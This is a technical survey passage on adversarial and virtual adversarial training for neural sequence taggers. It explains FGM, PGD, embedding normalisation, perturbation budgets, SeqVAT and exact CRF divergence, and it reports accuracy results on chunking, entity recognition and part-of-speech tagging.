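An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass, while FGM needs two of each, which roughly doubles the training time. A program that computes $g$ separately and then differentiates the whole mixed loss runs a third backward pass, because it repeats the work of step 3. Tagging new text takes no extra computation, since the perturbation is used only in training.

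Yasunaga and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in all their experiments. The value comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who kept their initial guess because it worked well enough. Miyato and colleagues add the two losses, as do Bekoulis, Deleu and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction*. The sum is twice the mixed loss with $\gamma = 0.5$. The difference hardly matters because both groups trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

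Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *SeqVAT*, chose their settings by grid search on development data and multiplied the perturbed loss by 0.6 before adding it to the clean loss. This equals a $\gamma$ of $1/1.6$, or about 0.63. The clean loss gets at least half the weight in all these experiments, but none of the papers shows that an equal split is best.

Dropout complicates the procedure because, if the second pass drops a different random set of units, the perturbation was computed for a slightly different network. Dropout on the embeddings can also erase part of the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues got their best results by applying this dropout before adding the perturbation.

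### Projected gradient descent

FGM computes the gradient at the original embeddings and follows it all the way to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the method for text embeddings as

$$\eta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\eta_t + \tau\, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\eta L(\hat\theta;\, s+\eta_t,\, y)$$

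Here $\tau$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at most $\epsilon$, and otherwise shortens it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The starting point $\eta_0$ is either zero or a small random vector. FGM is the special case of a single step of size $\epsilon$ from zero.

In the example of *They duck*, suppose PGD takes two steps of size 0.15 with the same limit of 0.2. The first step follows the original gradient to $(0.035, -0.046, 0, 0.138)$. If the loss has levelled off in the direction of *duck*, the new gradient might be $(0.6, -0.8, 0, 0)$. The second step then leads to $(0.125, -0.166, 0, 0.138)$, whose length of 0.25 exceeds the limit, so the projection shrinks it to $(0.100, -0.133, 0, 0.111)$. Because moving *duck* further no longer increased the loss, PGD puts more of the perturbation on *They*, whereas FGM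 put most of it on *duck*.

The projection matters only if the steps can take the perturbation past the limit $\epsilon$. *RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) gives $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps as the usual step size. If the perturbation starts at zero, steps of that size cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$, so the projection has no effect.

PGD with $K$ steps, starting from a zero perturbation, needs $K+1$ forward and $K+1$ backward passes, including those for the clean loss. Chen, Lv and Su count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. By this measure, an ordinary training step is equivalent to 3 forward passes, an FGM step to 6, and a PGD step to $3 + 3K$, which is 12 when $K = 3$. PGD training takes considerable time for large models. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) reports that one epoch of PGD training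 on the 25,000 IMDB reviews took about two hours with BERT-base on one GPU.

The extra steps are worthwhile only if they find a substantially different perturbation. Yang and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that the two had the same sign in over 90% of coordinates. This suggests that the gradient changes little from step to step, though coordinates with the same sign can differ in size, so the two perturbations may not be equally harmful.

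Mądry and colleagues similarly found that, for images and small $\epsilon$, the loss was often close to linear and a single step came close to the result of PGD. But networks trained on one-step perturbations with a large $\epsilon$ overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

Chen, Lv and Su ran a more direct test on sequence labelling. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on four entity recognition datasets. The table gives F1 on unaltered text.

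| Dataset | Entities | Ordinary training | FGM | PGD | FGM on half the batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5-chem | Chemicals | 93.33 | 93.61 | 93.68 | 93.64 |
| BC5-disease | Diseases | 85.62 | 85.96 | 85.80 | 85.93 |
| BC2GM | Genes | 84.52 | 84.82 | 84.95 | 84.82 |
| NCBI-disease | Diseases | 87.82 | 88.67 | 88.56 | 88.79 |

FGM and PGD each score higher on two datasets, by at most 0.16 points, and their averages differ by less than 0.02. PGD's extra passes therefore didn't improve clean accuracy here. Perturbing only a random half of the batches kept the gain over ordinary training and took 4.5 units per step instead of 6.

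Recent work still uses single steps for this reason. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a Bengali hate speech classifier trained with the sign method on every other pass over the data. In preliminary trials, this took half as long as training with PGD.

Dropout becomes a larger problem when a model uses several steps, because each step may be computed for a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore drop the same units at every step. On three small language-understanding tasks, this raised the median score by 0.5 to 1.8 points compared with choosing new units to drop at each step. The standard deviations across runs were about as large, at 0.7 to 1.3 points.

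### Normalising the embeddings

A perturbation of length 0.2 is large if the embeddings have length 1 but negligible if they have length 1,000. Training adjusts the embeddings, so it could reduce the perturbed loss just by making them longer.

Suppose training multiplies every embedding by $c$ and divides the weights applied to them by $c$. The tagger's output on ordinary text does not change, but the gradient with respect to the embeddings is now $g/c$, so the predicted increase in the loss falls from $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ to $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 / c$. With $c = 10$, the increase for *They duck* drops from 0.26 to 0.026, although the tagger has learned nothing about language. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks, where unbounded activations became very large.

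To rule this out, Miyato and colleagues give every coordinate of the embeddings a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a vocabulary of $n$ words, they replace the embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j \left(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\right)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the relative frequency of word $j$ in the training text, and the squaring and division apply to each coordinate separately. Multiplying the whole embedding table by $c$ now has no effect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor.

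Chen, Ruan and colleagues use the same formula with $1/n$ in place of $f_j$, so that every word in the vocabulary counts equally. The choice affects how long the vectors in actual sentences are. Take a single coordinate and a vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Frequency | Original value | Weighted by frequency | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 70% | 2 | 0.64 | 1.63 |
| *visited* | 10% | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |
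| *Mars* | 10% | −1 | −1.76 | −0.82 |
| *Watney* | 10% | −1 | −1.76 | −0.82 |

With frequency weighting, the average squared value across running text is exactly 1. Without it, the average is 1 across the vocabulary list but 2 across running text, because *the* is far from the average and makes up most of the text. A given $\epsilon$ is then smaller relative to the input than it appears, by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. If common words were close to the average, $\epsilon$ would be larger relative to the input than it appears. Frequency weighting is therefore better if $\epsilon$ is meant to be a fixed fraction of the input.

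The timing of normalisation also differs. Yasunaga and colleagues apply Miyato and colleagues' normalisation every time they feed embeddings to the network. Chen, Ruan and colleagues normalise at the start of each pass over the training data, so the embeddings can grow until the next pass. Yasunaga and colleagues also normalise the embeddings of their baseline tagger, so normalisation cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

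*Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* (2020) takes a simpler approach and scales the pretrained embeddings by the largest value in any of them. This keeps the initial vectors small, but the scale comes from the pretrained embeddings, so it would not stop the vectors from growing during training. Zhu and colleagues don't normalise the embeddings when they fine-tune pretrained transformers. Growth is probably less of a danger there, because fine-tuning is short and changes the embeddings little.

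### Choosing the perturbation size

Miyato and colleagues use one value of $\epsilon$ for every text in a dataset, and 5.0 worked very well on IMDB. After normalisation, the expected squared length of the input $s$ is $D$, so its typical length is $\sqrt D$. An average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so $D$ is about 61,000 and the typical length is about 247. A perturbation of length 5 is therefore about 2% as long as the input.

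A fixed $\epsilon$ is a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Yasunaga and colleagues, whose inputs are single sentences of very different lengths, therefore scale it:

$$\epsilon = \alpha \sqrt D$$

The table compares the two rules for embeddings of 256 numbers.

| Words in the text | Typical input length $\sqrt D$ | Fixed $\epsilon = 5$, as a share of the input | Scaled $\epsilon$ with $\alpha = 0.01$ |
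|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 7.0% | 0.72 |
| 239 | 247 | 2.0% | 2.5 |
| 800 | 453 | 1.1% | 4.5 |

The norm of the scaled perturbation is always 1% of the typical input norm. Equivalently, $\alpha$ is the root-mean-square change per coordinate when each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the perturbation would be as large as a typical input.

For a tagger with 100-dimensional word embeddings, a 20-word sentence has $D = 2{,}000$, not counting characters. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.45, while the input vector typically has a length of about 45. Including characters increases both figures. If the sentence has 90 letters with 30 numbers each, $D$ rises to 4,700 and $\epsilon$ to 0.69.

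Yasunaga and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose the most accurate one on each treebank's development data, which was 0.01 for the Penn Treebank and the Spanish treebank and 0.05 for the rest. This tuning gives the adversarially trained tagger an advantage, because the baseline has no such setting to adjust. Scoring on separate test data limits the advantage but may not remove it, which matters when the gains are only a few hundredths of a point.

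Distances between word vectors give an idea of how likely the labels are to stay correct under perturbations of these sizes. Two unrelated normalised vectors with 100 dimensions are typically about $\sqrt{200}$, or 14, apart. If a single word in the 20-word sentence received the entire perturbation, it would move by at most 3% of that distance with $\alpha = 0.01$, 16% with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 32% with $\alpha = 0.1$. Similar words are closer together than 14, so the larger values could plausibly move one word most of the way to another.

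Yasunaga and colleagues found that tagging accuracy peaked at a smaller perturbation size than embedding quality did. They measured embedding quality by the average cosine similarity between words with the same part of speech, where a higher value means that the embeddings separate the parts of speech more cleanly. This similarity rose from 0.422 without perturbation to 0.436 with $\alpha = 0.1$, then fell to 0.429 with $\alpha = 0.5$, while tagging accuracy was best with $\alpha = 0.01$ or $0.05$. They suggest that embeddings can adapt to large perturbations, but that such perturbations may effectively give the tagger a different sentence.

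Other experiments also support using small perturbations, though less uniformly. Bekoulis and colleagues used the same scaling for joint entity and relation extraction, with $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 0.05, after larger perturbations consistently lowered performance in early trials. In *Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT* (2020), values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 5 mostly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest values helped most consistently, while the largest produced many of the best scores but sometimes fell below the baseline.

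Raw values of $\epsilon$ from different papers are comparable only if the embeddings have the same scale and the limit applies to the same quantity. *Small Data, Big Noise* limits the change in each coordinate to 0.0001, and *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* limits it to 0.1. Shifting all $D$ coordinates by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length $0.1\sqrt D$, so these limits correspond to $\alpha$, not to Yasunaga and colleagues' $\epsilon$. A limit of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation only if the embeddings are normalised.

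### How one budget covers a whole sentence

The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the sentence, not to each word. If $g_i$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to word $i$, FGM moves that word's embedding by

$$r_i = \frac{\epsilon\, g_i}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \lVert r_i \rVert_2 = \epsilon\, \frac{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The squared lengths of these shifts add up to $\epsilon^2$. In *They duck*, the part of the gradient for *They* has length 0.5 and the part for *duck* has length 1.2, so *They* moves by 0.077 and *duck* by 0.185. Giving each word an equal limit of $0.2/\sqrt 2$, or 0.141, would reduce the predicted increase in the loss from 0.26 to 0.24.

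In the 20-word sentence with $\epsilon = 0.45$, dividing the perturbation evenly would move each word by 0.1. But if the loss depends almost entirely on one ambiguous word, that word could move by nearly 0.45 while the others stay almost still. This concentrates training on the words to which the loss is most sensitive. However, one word can move far even when the average perturbation is small, and that word may be one whose movement changes which tag is correct, like *the* in *We saw the duck*. Some methods for pretrained transformers therefore also limit the perturbation of each token.

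Yasunaga and colleagues also give words and characters one shared budget, so if the loss is much more sensitive to the word embeddings, the character embeddings barely move. Chen, Ruan and colleagues use the same two separate budgets for every sentence, 0.4 for the words and 0.2 for the characters, which guarantees that both move. With their 300-dimensional word embeddings, 0.4 is about 1% of $\sqrt D$ for the words of a five-word sentence and about 0.5% for those of a 20-word sentence, which is half the smallest share that Yasunaga and colleagues selected.

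## Adversarial losses for whole label sequences and for unlabelled text

The fast gradient method follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors. In a tagger with a CRF, this gradient reaches the vectors through the scores $P_{i,t}$ that the network computes for each token $i$ and tag $t$. The CRF therefore determines how much each token contributes to the perturbation.

### How the gradient passes through a CRF

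The CRF's loss is the logarithm of a sum over all tag sequences, minus the score of the correct sequence. *Phrase Grounding by Soft-Label Chain Conditional Random Field* (2019) gives its derivative with respect to the score of any sequence $\tilde y$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{score}(x,\tilde y)} = p(\tilde y \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[\tilde y = y]$$

This is the sequence's probability, minus 1 if the sequence is correct. The score $P_{i,t}$ contributes to every sequence in which token $i$ has tag $t$, and adding up the derivatives for those sequences gives

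$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_{i,t}} = p_i(t) - \mathbb{1}[t = y_i]$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the marginal probability of tag $t$ at position $i$, meaning the total probability of all sequences with that tag in that place. The forward–backward algorithm finds every marginal by dynamic programming, at about the same cost as the sum in the loss. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes the difference between label and marginal as the error signal that the network receives. Backpropagation turns it into a gradient for the vector of word $j$:

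$$g_j = \sum_i \sum_t \left(p_i(t) - \mathbb{1}[t = y_i]\right) \frac{\partial P_{i,t}}{\partial v_j}$$

Suppose a tagger reads *We saw the duck* and considers *duck* 60% likely to be a noun and 40% likely to be a verb. The noun score receives a signal of −0.4 and the verb score +0.4. If the tagger is 99% sure that *the* is a determiner, the determiner score receives only −0.01. Uncertain tokens produce a much stronger signal than tokens the tagger labels correctly with confidence, and confident mistakes produce the strongest. Because a BiLSTM reads the whole sentence, the signal from *duck* also reaches the vector for *the*.

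The transition table $A$ changes these signals. Suppose *duck* follows a determiner and the network scores noun and verb equally, but $A$ makes a noun four times as likely as a verb in that position. The marginal for noun rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. More of the perturbation then goes to tokens whose tags are not determined by the neighbouring tags.

### Virtual adversarial training

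The error signal contains the correct tag $y_i$, so ordinary adversarial training (AT) cannot use unlabelled text. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by comparing the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its own prediction on the clean input. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

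$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For word embeddings, the loss of virtual adversarial training (VAT) is

$$L_{\text{VAT}} = \text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid s;\hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s+\eta;\theta)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ that makes the divergence largest for the current parameters. AT is closely related. If the clean prediction is replaced by a distribution that puts all its probability on the correct label, the divergence becomes $-\log p(y \mid s+\eta;\theta)$, which is the loss of AT on the perturbed input.

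Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied VAT to IMDB film reviews, 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled, and reduced their classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. AT, which used only the labelled reviews, began to overfit later in training, and even its loss on perturbed test reviews rose. VAT kept the loss low on both the original and the perturbed test reviews.

VAT rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct. If the model mislabels an unlabelled sentence, the loss trains it to make the same mistake on the perturbed version. The model therefore has to learn the correct labels from the labelled examples, and VAT helps to the extent that nearby inputs have the same labels.

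### Finding a direction when the gradient is zero

FGM cannot find the VAT perturbation because it divides the gradient by its length, and at $\eta = 0$ both are zero. The clean and perturbed predictions are identical at that point, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues therefore use the curvature of the divergence. Close to the original input,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^\top H \eta$$

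where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply. For a 20-word sentence with 100 numbers per word, $H$ has four million entries, and computing its eigenvectors directly would take billions of operations at every training step.

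Power iteration finds the direction without constructing $H$. It starts with a random vector $d$ of length 1, multiplies it by $H$, scales the result back to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along the top eigenvector more than the rest. The product $Hd$ needs only one gradient, computed a tiny distance $\xi$ away from the original input:

$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\, \nabla_r \text{KL}\,\Big|_{r=\xi d}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\epsilon\, g}{\lVert g \rVert_2} \quad \text{with} \quad g = \nabla_r \text{KL}\,\Big|_{r=\xi d}$$

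The random start moves the input off the point where the gradient is zero. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) sets $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in its experiments on images.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, $H$ has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 along the two axes and the random start is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying $d$ by $H$ gives $(2.4, 0.8)$, which is about $(0.95, 0.32)$ when rescaled to unit length. A perturbation along the random start would produce 52% of the largest possible divergence, and one along the new direction would produce 92.5%.

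Miyato, Maeda and colleagues found that one step was enough on their image benchmarks and that more steps helped little. This makes sense for a classifier with few labels. A tiny perturbation can change the probabilities of $K$ labels in at most $K-1$ independent ways, so $H$ has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. With two labels there is at most one, and a single step finds its direction almost exactly. For a tagger with 45 tags and a 20-word sentence, $H$ can have up to 880, so one step may leave the perturbation further from the worst case.

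VAT concentrates on different tokens from AT. For a token with two possible tags, AT's error signal is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct tag, while the curvature of VAT's divergence is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the correct tag | AT: $1-p$ | VAT: $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

AT concentrates on mistakes, including confident ones. VAT concentrates on tokens near the boundary between two tags and largely leaves confident mistakes alone.

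Each VAT update takes up to three pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with two for FGM. Like AT, VAT treats $\eta$ as a constant in the parameter update. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues tried including the derivative of $\eta$, but the derivative was so volatile that the regularisation did not work. They improved results further by also holding the clean prediction constant, so that training moves only the perturbed prediction.

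### Per-token VAT and label transitions

The simplest way to apply VAT to a tagger is to treat every token as a separate classification. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, gives each token a distribution over tags, and the VAT loss adds up the divergences across tokens. The CRF is still used for the loss on labelled sentences, but not for the VAT loss. Chen, Ruan and colleagues object that this ignores transitions between labels. In their example from spoken requests, a song title is more likely to follow a singer's name than a travel company's.

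Per-token VAT bypasses the CRF, so it can train the network to resist perturbations that hardly affect the output. Suppose an entity recogniser tags *Mark* as B-PER with near certainty, while its scores for *Watney* favour I-PER and I-LOC equally. A perturbation that changes the softmax for *Watney* from 50–50 to 80–20 produces a divergence of 0.22 nats. But the CRF has learned that I-LOC cannot follow B-PER, so it predicts I-PER for *Watney* with near certainty before and after the perturbation.

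The per-token divergence can also underestimate a harmful perturbation. Suppose the recogniser scores person and place equally for both tokens of *Mark Watney*. The CRF allows only B-PER I-PER and B-LOC I-LOC, each with probability 0.5. A perturbation then shifts both softmax distributions to 60–40 in favour of a person. The per-token divergences add up to 0.04 nats. In the CRF, the two shifts reinforce each other and raise the probability of the person reading to $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or 69%, so the divergence between the sequence distributions is 0.08 nats.

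### SeqVAT

Chen, Ruan and colleagues designed SeqVAT to apply the divergence to whole label sequences. Since there are far too many sequences to list, the method keeps the $k$ most probable ones and groups the rest. For each sentence, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the tagger on the clean embeddings and use $k$-best Viterbi decoding, an extension of the usual Viterbi algorithm, to find the $k$ highest-scoring label sequences.
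2. Compute the CRF probability of each of these sequences. Subtract their sum from 1 to get the probability of all the others together. The result is a distribution with $k+1$ entries.
3. Add a tiny random vector to the embeddings, compute the probabilities of the same $k$ sequences and the new remainder, and take the gradient of the divergence between the two distributions.
4. Scale the gradient to the chosen perturbation sizes for words and characters.
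5. Run the tagger on the perturbed embeddings, compute the $k+1$ probabilities again, and use their divergence from the clean ones as the loss.

For labelled sentences, training adds this loss to the ordinary CRF loss. For unlabelled sentences it is the only loss.

Suppose $k = 3$. The clean probabilities are $(0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10)$, where the last entry is the remainder, and the perturbed ones are $(0.50, 0.25, 0.05, 0.20)$. The loss is

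$$0.70 \log \tfrac{0.70}{0.50} + 0.15 \log \tfrac{0.15}{0.25} + 0.05 \log \tfrac{0.05}{0.05} + 0.10 \log \tfrac{0.10}{0.20} \approx 0.236 - 0.077 + 0 - 0.069 = 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

Grouping sequences can only reduce the divergence, because it leaves out probability changes within the group. Suppose the remainder consists of two sequences whose probabilities change from 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.02 and 0.18. The full divergence is then 0.27 nats, three times the value that SeqVAT computes.

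The remainder can be large. In a 20-word sentence where each word independently has one tag with probability 95% and another with probability 5%, the best sequence has a probability of only 36%, and the next two have about 2% each. With $k = 3$, 60% of the probability falls into the remainder, and with $k = 9$ it is still 49%. SeqVAT therefore discards most detail for long or uncertain sentences, even though VAT has the most effect on uncertain tokens.

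### Computing the divergence exactly

The divergence between two CRFs can be computed without listing the probability of every label sequence, because a sequence's score is a sum of terms that each involve one tag or two adjacent tags. The CRF's loss can be computed without a list for the same reason. Chen and colleagues justify the approximation by saying that the full distribution over label sequences is impossible to compute, which is true of listing the probabilities one by one but doesn't rule out computing the divergence.

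*Structural Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this fact a few months after SeqVAT appeared. Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. When both are CRFs, the paper computes the cross-entropy between them exactly from the teacher's marginals for pairs of adjacent tags and the student's normalising sum. Cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which stays constant while the student trains.

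In VAT, the clean prediction $p$ takes the teacher's place and the perturbed prediction $q$ takes the student's. Let $Z$ be the sum of $\exp \text{score}(x,\tilde y)$ over all sequences, and let a prime mark quantities from the perturbed pass. Then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i,t} p_i(t)\left(P_{i,t} - P'_{i,t}\right) + \sum_{i,t,u} p_i(t,u)\left(A_{t,u} - A'_{t,u}\right) + \log Z' - \log Z$$

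where $p_i(t,u)$ is the clean probability of tag $t$ at position $i$ followed by tag $u$. Perturbing the embeddings does not change the transition table, so the second sum is zero during the search for $\eta$, and single-token marginals are enough. The parameter update still needs the pairwise marginals, because the clean copy of $A$ is then a constant while the other copy is being trained.

We can check this on the ambiguous *Mark Watney*. If all the clean scores are 0, then $Z = 2$ for the two permitted sequences. Raising the person score by $\log 1.5$ at both tokens gives $Z' = 1.5^2 + 1 = 3.25$. The first sum is $2 \times 0.5 \times (-\log 1.5) = -0.405$, and $\log(3.25/2)$ is 0.485. The total is 0.08 nats, which matches the result from listing the sequences.

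The derivative of the exact divergence has the same form as the error signal for AT:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial P'_{i,t}} = q_i(t) - p_i(t)$$

The clean marginal replaces the correct label. The forward–backward algorithm computes both marginals. SeqVAT already needs a similar computation for $Z$, as well as the $k$-best search, so the approximation doesn't obviously save computation.

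It is less clear whether the exact version would train better taggers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared several distillation objectives for a CRF entity recogniser in four languages. Average F1 was 87.36 without distillation, 87.64 with a weighted list of the teacher's best sequences, 87.72 with per-token marginals and 87.97 with the exact objective. The list of best sequences, which most resembles SeqVAT, improved F1 by less than half as much as the exact objective. However, this ranking may not hold for VAT, because VAT compares a model with itself, whereas a teacher's predictions contain information that the student lacks.

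Exact objectives also make poor use of parallel hardware, because dynamic programming works through a sentence step by step. *Efficient Sub-structured Knowledge Distillation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by matching the teacher's and student's predictions separately on small parts of the output. The method halved the time per training epoch and gave better results than earlier distillation methods on two tasks. Computing the exact divergence over whole sequences is feasible, but a local objective may work just as well.

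### Results with labelled text

Chen and colleagues tested SeqVAT on a tagger with a character network, two BiLSTM layers and a CRF. The table gives span F1 for chunking on CoNLL-2000 and entity recognition on CoNLL-2003, with and without the CRF layer.

| Training | Chunking, no CRF | Chunking, CRF | Entities, no CRF | Entities, CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.68 | 95.18 | 90.59 | 91.20 |
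| AT | 95.03 | 95.30 | 90.95 | 91.63 |
| Per-token VAT | 94.89 | 95.21 | 90.87 | 91.55 |
| SeqVAT | – | 95.45 | – | 91.76 |

The chunking scores fit the argument about transitions. Per-token VAT added 0.21 points without a CRF but only 0.03 with one, and SeqVAT added 0.27. The entity scores fit it less well, because per-token VAT helped slightly more with the CRF than without it. SeqVAT scored highest on both tasks, but its lead over AT was only 0.15 points for chunking and 0.13 for entities.

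Chen and colleagues' baseline for entities is surprisingly high. They say they started from random word embeddings, yet the baseline scores 91.20, almost equal to the 91.21 that Ma and Hovy obtained with pretrained embeddings. Ma and Hovy's tagger lost more than ten points with random embeddings. Chen and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, so comparisons within their table are safer than comparisons with other papers.

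They also tested slot filling, which labels the parts of a spoken request, such as a song title. The data came from six domains of an internal Amazon dataset, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment. All the taggers in this table have a CRF.

| Domain | Labelled training sentences | Ordinary | AT | Per-token VAT | SeqVAT | SeqVAT with unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
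| Cook | 306,155 | 88.53 | 88.93 | 88.62 | 88.90 | 89.05 |
| Joke | 230,835 | 87.97 | 88.32 | 88.19 | 88.46 | 88.87 |
| Assist | 164,364 | 84.99 | 85.26 | 85.05 | 85.28 | 85.86 |
| Booking | 121,067 | 93.04 | 93.21 | 93.11 | 93.23 | 93.74 |
| News | 116,841 | 90.32 | 90.46 | 90.38 | 90.81 | 91.57 |
| Sporting | 26,763 | 86.67 | 87.66 | 87.20 | 87.79 | 88.43 |

With labelled text alone, SeqVAT improved on ordinary training by an average of 0.49 points and on AT by 0.1. The largest improvement by far, 1.12 points, was in the domain with the least training data, as one would expect from a regulariser. AT did better than per-token VAT in every domain and on both CoNLL datasets. When labels are available, replacing them with the model's own predictions therefore helps only if the loss also takes account of the CRF, and then only slightly.

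Chen and colleagues report that all of SeqVAT's improvements over other methods are statistically significant at the 5% level. In Booking and Assist, its lead over AT is 0.02 points. They do not give the number of training runs or the variation between them, so differences this small are hard to judge.

SeqVAT also has another setting to tune, $k$. Chen and colleagues found that the best $k$ differed between datasets, and chose 3 for the two news datasets and 9 for spoken requests. If a larger $k$ mattered only because it brought the loss closer to the full divergence, accuracy should rise with $k$ and then level off. A small $k$ may have worked best on some datasets by chance, or because ignoring improbable sequences helps. If ignoring them helps, the exact divergence might do worse than the approximation. Training the same taggers with the exact loss would show whether it does.

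### Results with unlabelled text

For the CoNLL tasks, Chen and colleagues took unlabelled sentences from a large collection of news text, about 20 times as many as in the training sets. They compared SeqVAT with per-token VAT and three other ways of using these sentences. Self-training adds the model's own predictions to the training data as if they were correct labels. Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions. Cross-view training makes predictions from part of a sentence agree with those from the whole.

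| Method | Chunking | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 95.27 | 91.66 |
| Entropy minimisation | 95.91 | 91.69 |
| Per-token VAT | 96.12 | 91.70 |
| Cross-view training | 96.19 | 92.08 |
| SeqVAT | 96.34 | 92.27 |

Unlabelled text raised SeqVAT's chunking score by 0.89 points, far more than its gain over AT with labelled text alone. Per-token VAT gained 0.91 points, so this improvement does not depend on involving the CRF. The CRF seems to matter more for entities, where unlabelled text added 0.51 points to SeqVAT but only 0.15 to per-token VAT. In slot filling, SeqVAT with unlabelled text scored highest in all six domains, while per-token VAT fell to 84.97 in the Assist domain, just below ordinary training on labelled text.

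The ranking on chunking also depended on the amount of unlabelled text. Cross-view training did better with a small amount, but SeqVAT overtook it as the amount grew. On entity recognition, SeqVAT did better at every amount tested.

A later comparison found much smaller benefits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Low-resource Neural Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned BERT on six entity recognition and slot-filling datasets with ten labelled examples per class, and treated the remaining training sentences as unlabelled. Average F1 was 69.79 with fine-tuning alone, 69.90 with cross-view training, 70.14 with VAT and 70.23 with SeqVAT. On film-related queries, both VAT and SeqVAT scored below fine-tuning alone. Plain self-training reached 71.25, ahead of SeqVAT, which is the reverse of what Chen and colleagues had found. Wang, Wang and colleagues' own version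 of self-training, which trains only on the more reliable predicted labels, reached 77.78.

With so few labels, many of the model's initial predictions are wrong, and VAT cannot correct a confident mistake. The output layer may also have put SeqVAT at a disadvantage. By default, Wang, Wang and colleagues used a softmax for each token instead of a CRF, and without a transition table, SeqVAT loses its main advantage over per-token VAT.

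## Reported accuracy in tagging, chunking and entity recognition

Most of the evidence that adversarial training (AT) improves a tagger's accuracy on clean text comes from LSTM taggers from 2017 to 2020. Yasunaga and colleagues ran the broadest tests, covering part-of-speech tagging in 27 languages and chunking and entity recognition in English.

### The main results

Yasunaga and colleagues' baseline is a BiLSTM-CRF much like Ma and Hovy's, except that a BiLSTM encodes the characters instead of a convolutional network. It starts from pretrained word vectors, which have 100 dimensions for English and 64 for the other languages. Both the baseline and the AT tagger use dropout of 0.5 on the embeddings and the BiLSTM outputs, and early stopping based on development data. The AT tagger adds the perturbed loss, with a perturbation scale $\alpha$ tuned on the same development data. Each experiment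 was run three times.

The last column of the table divides the gain by the baseline's distance from 100, which gives the share of errors that AT removed.

| Task | Baseline | AT | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Penn Treebank (accuracy) | 97.54 | 97.58 | 0.04 | 1.6% |
| Tagging, 21 larger Universal Dependencies treebanks (accuracy) | 96.45 | 96.65 | 0.20 | 5.6% |
| Tagging, 6 low-resource treebanks (accuracy) | 91.20 | 91.55 | 0.35 | 4.0% |
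| Chunking, CoNLL-2000 (F1) | 95.18 | 95.25 | 0.07 | 1.5% |
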